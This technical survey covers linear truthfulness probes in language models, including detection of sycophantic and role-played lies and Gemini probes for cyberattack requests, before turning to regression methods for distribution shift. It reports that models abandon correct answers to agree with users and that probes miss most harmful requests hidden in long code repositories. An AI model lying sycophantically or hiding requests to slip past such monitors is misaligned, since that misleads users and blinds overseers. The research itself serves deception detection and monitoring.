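Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that there are both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to a science question to agree with the user. For a further set, which they call *expectation-inverted*, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement in that set counts as a lie, because the user expects a false one.

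Each probe scored above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every domain.

The inverted set resembles negation, except that literal truth, the core feature for negated statements, is now the spurious one. Let e be 1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for an inverted one. The coordinates (y, ye) are (y, y) for ordinary statements and (y, −y) for inverted ones, but the label to predict is ye. A developer has to decide whether the probe should detect false statements or departures from what the user expects, because the two targets have the same labels on ordinary statements.

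To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weights w_A of the original probe with the weights w_B of a probe trained on the test domain, using

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Take the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If the test data have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the coordinate on which the probes disagree hardly varies.

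Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most differences between two weight vectors had no effect on the scores. The close fit is less surprising given that the probe w_B separates the test data almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow those of w_B must do the same. Calculating the measure also requires labelled data from the test domain, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one on a new kind of lie.

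Further training of a language model can change which probes transfer. Probes trained on factual and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Ying and colleagues also separated the general directions from the domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains, projected the activations onto the orthogonal complement of its weights, and repeated this several times. After they had removed the general directions, a probe trained on one domain could still classify that domain accurately but was near chance on the others. A probe trained on a narrow dataset can use general directions, domain-specific directions, or both.

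### Missing variation or no common direction

A failed transfer has several possible causes, and two further probes help to tell them apart:

| Probe trained within each domain | Probe trained on all domains | Likely cause of failed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Narrow training data left the choice of direction open |
| Works | Fails | The domains share no linear rule at that layer |
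| Fails | Fails | At least one domain has no usable linear signal there |

The middle row would apply to negation if the model had only the polarity-sensitive coordinate. That coordinate would need a positive weight for affirmative statements and a negative weight for negated ones, so no single weight would work for both. More varied data would reveal the problem but not fix it.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The four types of probe performed similarly on the stronger models. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the language model rather than the probing method.

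Their experiment can't establish this, because the probes were trained without negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B, one of the models in which transfer failed on two topics. The trend across models is still informative. It would arise if the general coordinate grows relative to the polarity-sensitive one as models improve, which would make the same incomplete training data less harmful.

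Success with a joint probe is also weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems. Suppose statements from one domain have activations (y, 0, 0) and those from another have (0, y, 0). The weights (1, 1, 0) classify both perfectly, although the domains share no direction. On a third domain, with activations (0, 0, y), the probe gives every statement a score of 0. Many such combinations are possible when activations have thousands of dimensions.

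Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves to explain the results of adding truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. On 1,024 factual questions, domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, only some of which help with factual questions.

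Testing probes on domains left out of the joint training set gives better evidence of a common direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that variety mattered more than the number of examples. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while those trained on many datasets generalised well across tasks. This supports a partly general truth signal, though sycophantic lies show that it doesn't extend to every new domain.

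Tasks that require several steps provide the clearest candidates for a missing signal. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length scored about 1.0 with two cities and about 0.75 with five, and most of the drop occurred between two and three cities. The probe trained on lists of two scored about 0.6 on lists of five. Scores declined similarly in arithmetic, where probes trained on equations with two operations scored about 0.65 on equations with three.

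All these statements rely on the same information about where cities are, so a lack of that information is not the reason. The model may not compute the answer while processing the statement, which would leave nothing for a probe to detect. Some of the signal could also lie in directions with little variation that 1,400 training examples were too few to reveal, although that number was enough for lists of two.

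### Longer inputs

Probes must also work on texts much longer than those in their training set. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations where the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results significantly. The phrase gives every input the same ending, so the last token's activations vary less for reasons unrelated to lying.

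*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) measures how prompt length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The standard training set contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. For the long test cases, the researchers hid a harmful request among whole code repositories. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each probe missed.

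| Probe | Short prompts | Several turns | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 |

The probe in the top row averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score of a long text. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 100 others score −1 each, the average is 4.5. With 899,900 others, the average falls to −0.999, although the harmful tokens still score 10 each.

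The next row suggests that dilution is the main cause. This probe is trained the same way as the one above it, but in use it reports the highest moving average along the text. It misses few long attacks, so the learned direction must still respond to them. It also raises many false alarms, because a long text offers many chances for a high score. The probe flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 8.2% for the plain average, and 13.6% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5%.

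An attention probe passes the activations through a small network and learns how much weight to give each token. It also missed most long attacks until its training set included some, and then it missed almost none. That training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts, and it barely helped with multi-turn conversations, where the probe still missed 29% of attacks.

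## How to measure exposure to unseen directions and reduce it

A developer who can't collect the missing kind of training example, such as long prompts for a probe, can still measure how much of a new input lies in directions the training data never covered.

### The distance from the training data

For a single input x, this amount is the length of P⊥x, which is the distance from x to the reference subspace. Lenth's package for R rejects predictions when this length is too large relative to the length of x. Raginsky and Recht extend the distance to a whole dataset. For m new inputs z, they define a dissimilarity D by

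D² = max (1/m) Σ (z·h)²,

where the maximum runs over vectors h of length 1 that are orthogonal to every training input. Adding such an h to the weights changes no training prediction. D² is therefore the largest mean squared change in the new predictions that a unit change in the weights can cause without affecting the training predictions.

If M is the average of zzᵀ over the new inputs, the sum divided by m is hᵀMh, so D² is the largest eigenvalue of P⊥MP⊥, the second-moment matrix of the new data restricted to the unconstrained directions. For a single new input, D reduces to the length of P⊥x.

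D limits the error of a minimum-norm fit. Let ŵ be the minimum-norm fit to the training data, and let w_all be the minimum-norm fit to the training and new data together, assuming that both exist. The two fits agree on every training input, so their difference h = w_all − ŵ is orthogonal to all of them. On a new input z the correct label is w_all·z, so the error of ŵ is h·z, and its mean square is at most D²‖h‖². Since ŵ lies in the reference subspace, it is orthogonal to h, and Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖h‖² = ‖w_all‖² − ‖ŵ‖². Therefore

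mean squared error on the new data ≤ D² (‖w_all‖² − ‖ŵ‖²).

The result goes back to Golomb and Weinberger (1959). For one new input, it holds with equality. In the house example, the minimum-norm weights (1, 1) predict a price of 4 for the house at (3, 1), and D² is 2. If the real price is 6, the shortest weights that fit all the houses, including this one, are (2, 0). The squared length rises from 2 to 4, and multiplying that increase of 2 by D² gives 4, which equals the squared error, (6 − 4)².

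With several new inputs, the error can be well below the bound. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0, 0), with label 2, so ŵ = (2, 0, 0). The new inputs are (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). In the two unconstrained directions, M is diagonal with entries 4.5 and 0.5, so D² = 4.5. The table compares three possible true weight vectors, all of the same length.

| True weights | Bound | Actual mean squared error |
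|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.83, 0) | 36 | 36 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 36 | 20 |
| (2, 0, 2.83) | 36 | 4 |

The inputs determine D but not which row is right. Even the bound of 36 requires ‖w_all‖, which depends on the new labels. A developer without those labels can assume that the true weights have length at most B and use B² − ‖ŵ‖² instead, but cannot check that assumption in the unconstrained directions using the training data. Whether B is large enough also depends on the units. Recording the second feature in units ten times as large makes its contribution to D ten times smaller but its true weight ten times larger, so the old value of B may be too small.

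When there are many features, D is easier to compute from dot products. Let K_tt contain the dot products among the training inputs, K_nn those among the new inputs, and K_nt those between new and training inputs. If K_tt is invertible, D² is the largest eigenvalue of K_nn − K_nt K_tt⁻¹ K_ntᵀ, divided by m. Raginsky and Recht's printed formula for this uses the null space of the wrong matrix. For one training input and one new input, both of length 1, with dot product 0.6, it gives 0.42 instead of the correct 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The mistake doesn't affect their definition or the bound.

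The single-input equality also limits how often unseen directions can cause large errors in a model that keeps learning. Suppose the labels are noiseless and the developer recomputes the minimum-norm fit after each new label, starting from zero weights. Each squared error equals D² times the resulting increase in the squared length of the weights. If no input is longer than R, then D² is at most R². The increases add up to at most ‖w*‖², where w* is the vector of true weights, so the squared errors add up to at most R²‖w*‖², however the inputs shift. With R = 5 and ‖w*‖ = 2, the total is at most 100, so no more than four predictions can be off by 5 or more.

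D can miss exposure because it is zero whenever the training inputs span the whole feature space. A little measurement noise is enough to make them span it, without making the model any safer.

### When the worst case is known only within limits

A direction can even vary a great deal in training without revealing its effect on the label. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a linear model with several environments, such as different laboratories. In environment e,

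x = A_e + η and y = β*·x + ξ.

The environments differ only in the shift A_e, which is zero in a reference environment. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution in every environment, but they may be correlated, for example when an unmeasured cause affects both x and y.

Suppose there is one feature, η has variance 1, and ordinary regression in the reference environment gives a slope of 1. This slope is β* plus the covariance of η and ξ, so β* could be 1 with no covariance, 0 with a covariance of 1, or −1 with a covariance of 2. A second environment that raises the average of x by 3 would determine β*, because it would raise the average of y by 3β*. In general, the training environments determine β* only along the directions in which they shift.

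A prediction slope of b has an expected squared error of

γ′(β* − b)² + (1 − b)²

plus unavoidable noise, where γ′ is the mean square of a future shift in the feature. If β* can be anything between −1 and 1, the error of the slope b = 0.6 at γ′ = 1 is somewhere between 0.16 and 2.72. More data from the reference environment cannot narrow this range. The error is *partially identified*, meaning that the training distributions determine a set of possible values and not a single one.

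Kostin and colleagues choose the weights that minimize the upper end of the error range, which in this example is γ′(1 + |b|)² + (1 − b)².

| Size of new shift, γ′ | Best slope | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.00 | 16.00 |

With many features, their method minimises

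γ′(C_u + ‖w_new‖)² + γ(β_S − w)·M_S(β_S − w) + reference error.

Here w_new is the part of the weights in the new shift directions, and C_u is the maximum possible length of the undetermined part of β*. The middle term covers stronger versions of the shifts seen in training, where β_S is the part of β* that the environments determine, M_S describes the directions of those shifts, and γ sets their strength. Once the new shifts are large enough, the best weights in the new directions are exactly zero. Even then, the worst-case error grows in proportion to γ′ for any method.

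The method was tested on data on the activity of 622 genes in single cells, including cells in which researchers had knocked out a gene. For each of 28 target genes, the features were the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three was knocked out. The test sets mixed cells with that knockout and cells in which a different one of the three was knocked out, in four proportions.

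When the test set contained only the familiar knockout, *anchor regression* and a related method did best. Anchor regression protects against stronger versions of the training shifts. Once some knockouts were new, both methods did worse than ordinary regression. Kostin and colleagues' method did better than all of them, and its lead grew with the share of new knockouts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

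The main objection is that the user must supply both the size of the possible shifts and the limit on β*, and these choices can determine the result. In the one-feature example with γ′ = 0.25, raising the limit on |β*| from 1 to 4 lowers the best slope from 0.6 to 0. A user who chooses very cautious values therefore gets a model that ignores useful features.

### Unlabelled test inputs

Deleting a suspicious feature only replaces one guess about unseen directions with another, and pre-training alone generally leaves the biases of the reference dataset in place. Other methods add new information, and the easiest kind to get is a set of test inputs without labels. *Out of the Ordinary* (Eyre, Creager and colleagues, 2023) uses such inputs to correct a regression model after training.

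Label noise makes least-squares weights unreliable along the directions of low training variance that D misses. Eyre and colleagues call it *spectral inflation* when the test inputs vary much more along such a direction than the training inputs did. Their method, the Spectral Adapted Regressor (SpAR), addresses these directions.

SpAR computes the eigenvectors of the test inputs' second-moment matrix. For each eigenvector e, with eigenvalue μ, it either keeps the fitted weight ŵ·e or sets it to zero. The expected squared errors are

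keep: μσ² eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹e,  remove: μ(w*·e)²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Keeping the weight preserves its noise, and removing it discards whatever real signal the direction contains. Because w* is unknown, SpAR substitutes ŵ and removes the direction if (ŵ·e)² is at most 10.8 times σ² eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹e. The factor 10.8 comes from the setting used in all the reported experiments on real and image data. A fitted weight must therefore be more than about 3.3 standard errors from zero to survive.

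The eigenvalue μ appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels, so how much the variance of the test inputs has grown does not affect the decision. The test inputs only determine which directions SpAR examines.

The strict threshold can remove useful directions. For example, a core feature c and a spurious feature s might have correlation 0.99 in training and −0.99 afterward, with true weights (1, 0) and noise of variance 1. In the direction of their difference, the true weight has size 0.71, and its estimate from 1,000 training examples has a standard error of 0.32. Keeping the estimate would give one-fifth the expected squared error of removing it, but SpAR would remove it in about 85% of such datasets. The remaining weights would be about (½, ½), so the model would rely on s as much as on c.

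Eyre and colleagues simulated two features with variances of 5 and 0.00001 in the training data and 1 and 40 in the test data. Least squares had an average total squared error of 2.54 million on the test set. SpAR reduced this error to 2.81 when the labels depended almost entirely on the first feature, but only to 159,000 when they depended almost entirely on the second.

Improvements on real and image data were much smaller. The table shows results for ordinarily trained networks, with SpAR applied to the last layer.

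| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images) | Worst-group correlation, higher is better | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| RCF-MNIST (rotation of clothing images) | Error, lower is better | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ChairAngles-Tails (rotation of chairs) | Error, lower is better | 6.79 | 6.75 |

On PovertyMap, the worst-group correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the five data splits, so a gain of 0.015 is weak evidence. RCF-MNIST tests spurious features most directly, because colour correlates with rotation in training and the correlation reverses in the test data. The gain there was less than 1%, probably because a strong spurious correlation produces a weight well above its standard error, and SpAR keeps such weights.

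The theory also assumes that the test inputs lie in the span of the training inputs. The minimum-norm weight is already zero in an unconstrained direction, so SpAR removes nothing there.

### Several training environments

Labelled data from several environments can show which features have an unstable relation to the label. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the classifier. It is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in any environment.

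Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, find the core features more directly. In their model, the core features have the same distribution within each class everywhere, while the averages of the spurious features change. Suppose there is one core feature and two spurious ones, and the positive examples have these averages:

| Environment | Core | Spurious 1 | Spurious 2 |
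|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The differences between the rows, (0, 2, −1) and (0, 1, 2), span both spurious features. The method ISR-Mean removes the directions along which the averages differ and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains, here the core feature.

With only the first two environments, ISR-Mean would remove (0, 2, −1) and leave the combination s₁ + 2s₂. This combination averages 2 in both environments, so it looks as stable as the core feature, but it averages −3 in the third. The environments have to differ along every spurious direction, just as training inputs have to vary along every direction whose weight they need to determine.

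If the spurious features have d_s dimensions, the methods need the following numbers of environments:

| Method | Environments needed | With d_s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 1 | 101 |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | 101 |
| ISR-Multiclass, k classes | d_s/k, rounded up, + 1 | 11 for ten classes |
| ISR-Regression | d_s + 1 | 101 |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 |

ISR-Multiclass needs fewer environments because each class provides its own differences between averages. ISR-Cov compares covariance matrices within a class. The core part is the same in both environments, so subtracting one matrix from the other cancels it and identifies the spurious directions. Two environments are enough only under the assumption that the variance of every spurious feature changes by the same amount. ISR-Cov would miss a spurious feature with the same variance in both environments.

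These numbers apply when each environment has unlimited data, and the result for IRM also requires training to find the best solution to its non-convex problem. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which IRM fails in simple models, including cases with nonlinear predictors. Wald and colleagues showed that invariance penalties can also stop working once a model fits all its training data. If positive patients are sicker in one hospital than in another, the average of a core feature differs too, and ISR-Mean removes that feature as if it were spurious.

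In simulations with five core and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal classifier once there were six or more environments, as the theory predicts. ISR-Cov needed only two environments when its assumption held. Wang and colleagues then applied both methods to the features of trained networks and replaced the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for networks trained in the ordinary way.

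| Data | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |

Average accuracy changed less. On CelebA, ISR-Cov lowered it from 95.1% to 90.1%, and on Waterbirds it raised it from 86.7% to 90.5%.

These gains are large, but the "environments" were the spurious attributes themselves, such as land and water backgrounds, so somebody had already identified the spurious feature and labelled it in the training examples. GroupDRO, which uses such labels during training to reduce the loss of the worst group, reached 90.8% on Waterbirds, 88.2% on CelebA and 78.4% on MultiNLI without ISR. Unlike GroupDRO, ISR doesn't require retraining the network, and it needs fewer labels. With background labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4%.

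The guarantees also don't always carry over to real features. With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction, and ISR-Cov should do better. But on features from a pre-trained CLIP model, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%.

### Group-balanced data for the last layer

A simpler repair is possible when the groups are labeled. *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, trains a network as usual and then retrains only its last layer on a smaller dataset in which all groups count equally.

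The linear theory explains why this can work. In the earlier example, where c and s had a correlation of 0.99, a ridge penalty of 0.01 gave weights of about (0.75, 0.25). Giving the four combinations of c = ±1 and s = ±1 equal sample weight raises the variance along the difference between the features from 0.01 to 1, and the same penalty then gives weights of (0.99, 0).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined DFR with pre-training, reasoning that the two address different failures. They used WILDS-FMoW, a satellite image dataset in which a model trains on pictures from 2002 to 2012 and then classifies pictures from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy also differs between regions, so a good model has to handle later years and avoid regional bias. They therefore measured worst-group accuracy across regions.

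They compared a pre-trained CLIP model, DFR, and the combination of the two with a baseline of 100 networks trained from scratch on subsets of different sizes. Pre-training and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. Over 64 trials, the images that pre-training usually corrected overlapped little with those that DFR usually corrected, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

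DFR used a validation set from outside the reference distribution, so the new last layer could have learned something about the shift itself as well as about regional balance.

A second experiment gave weaker support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that 80% of the reference images had the colour of their class. The shifted images had random tints and black borders. Pre-training was meant to help with the borders, and training on randomly tinted images removed the bias. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data but not the highest effective robustness, and the two repairs corrected more of the same images than in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that this is because every shifted image had both a random tint and a border.

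DFR retrains only the last layer, so it cannot restore a core feature that the network never computed. Its results also depend on how the groups are balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues draw balanced subsets of the data and average the resulting layers, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep all the examples and weight them differently. Such weights can lose their effect once the last layer separates the examples perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues found for whole networks.

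### Counterfactual images

New examples can supply the missing variation directly. If a pre-trained model already handles unfamiliar inputs well, it may not need many new examples, or diverse ones. Bias is also easier to remove from a small dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a cue.

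An image-editing model changed blond hair to brown or black, and other hair to blond, in photographs of women. The model sometimes changed skin tone or eye colour too, so only the changes inside the hair region were kept. A set of 64 images consisted of 32 originals and their edited versions.

The two images in each pair differ only in hair. If h = ±1 codes hair colour and g codes any other attribute, the pair has inputs (1, g) and (−1, g) with labels 1 and −1. Multiplying each input by its label and adding the results gives (2, 0), so the first gradient step from zero weights leaves the weight on g at zero. Gender never varies in this dataset, so weight on it would only act as an intercept, which the model doesn't need because there are equal numbers of blond and non-blond images.

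Fine-tuning a CLIP model on all of CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, gave very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on the 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, averaged over 64 random choices of images. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust but needed many more images to reach a comparable accuracy. The pre-trained model's 64 images included no men, but it did better on photographs of men than networks trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women.

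The editing may not have been essential. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, and again got an accurate and robust model, although they found the edited images more effective. Using only women, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond examples, already removes the link between gender and hair colour.

The starting point may also explain part of the result. The CLIP model began as a classifier based on the descriptions "blond" and "non-blond", and fine-tuning updated it only 16 times, once for each pass through a single batch of 64 images. Testing the classifier before fine-tuning would show how much robustness the 64 images added.

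Editing can also introduce a new spurious feature. If 24% of the original photographs show blond women, then 76% of the blond images in the final dataset are edited, and any visible trace of editing helps predict the label. Starting with equal numbers of blond and non-blond originals avoids this. The method also requires knowing which feature is core and having a tool that changes only that feature.

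Another option is to average a fine-tuned model with the pre-trained classifier it started from, using either their weights or their outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can help even against dataset bias, because the original classifier never saw the biased dataset. In the linear theorem, the two models have the same weights in every unconstrained direction, because fine-tuning does not change those weights. Averaging therefore changes the weights only in the directions that the reference data determined, which are the ones the data's bias affects. It also loses some of what the model correctly learned there, though in some experiments accuracy on the reference distribution did not fall.
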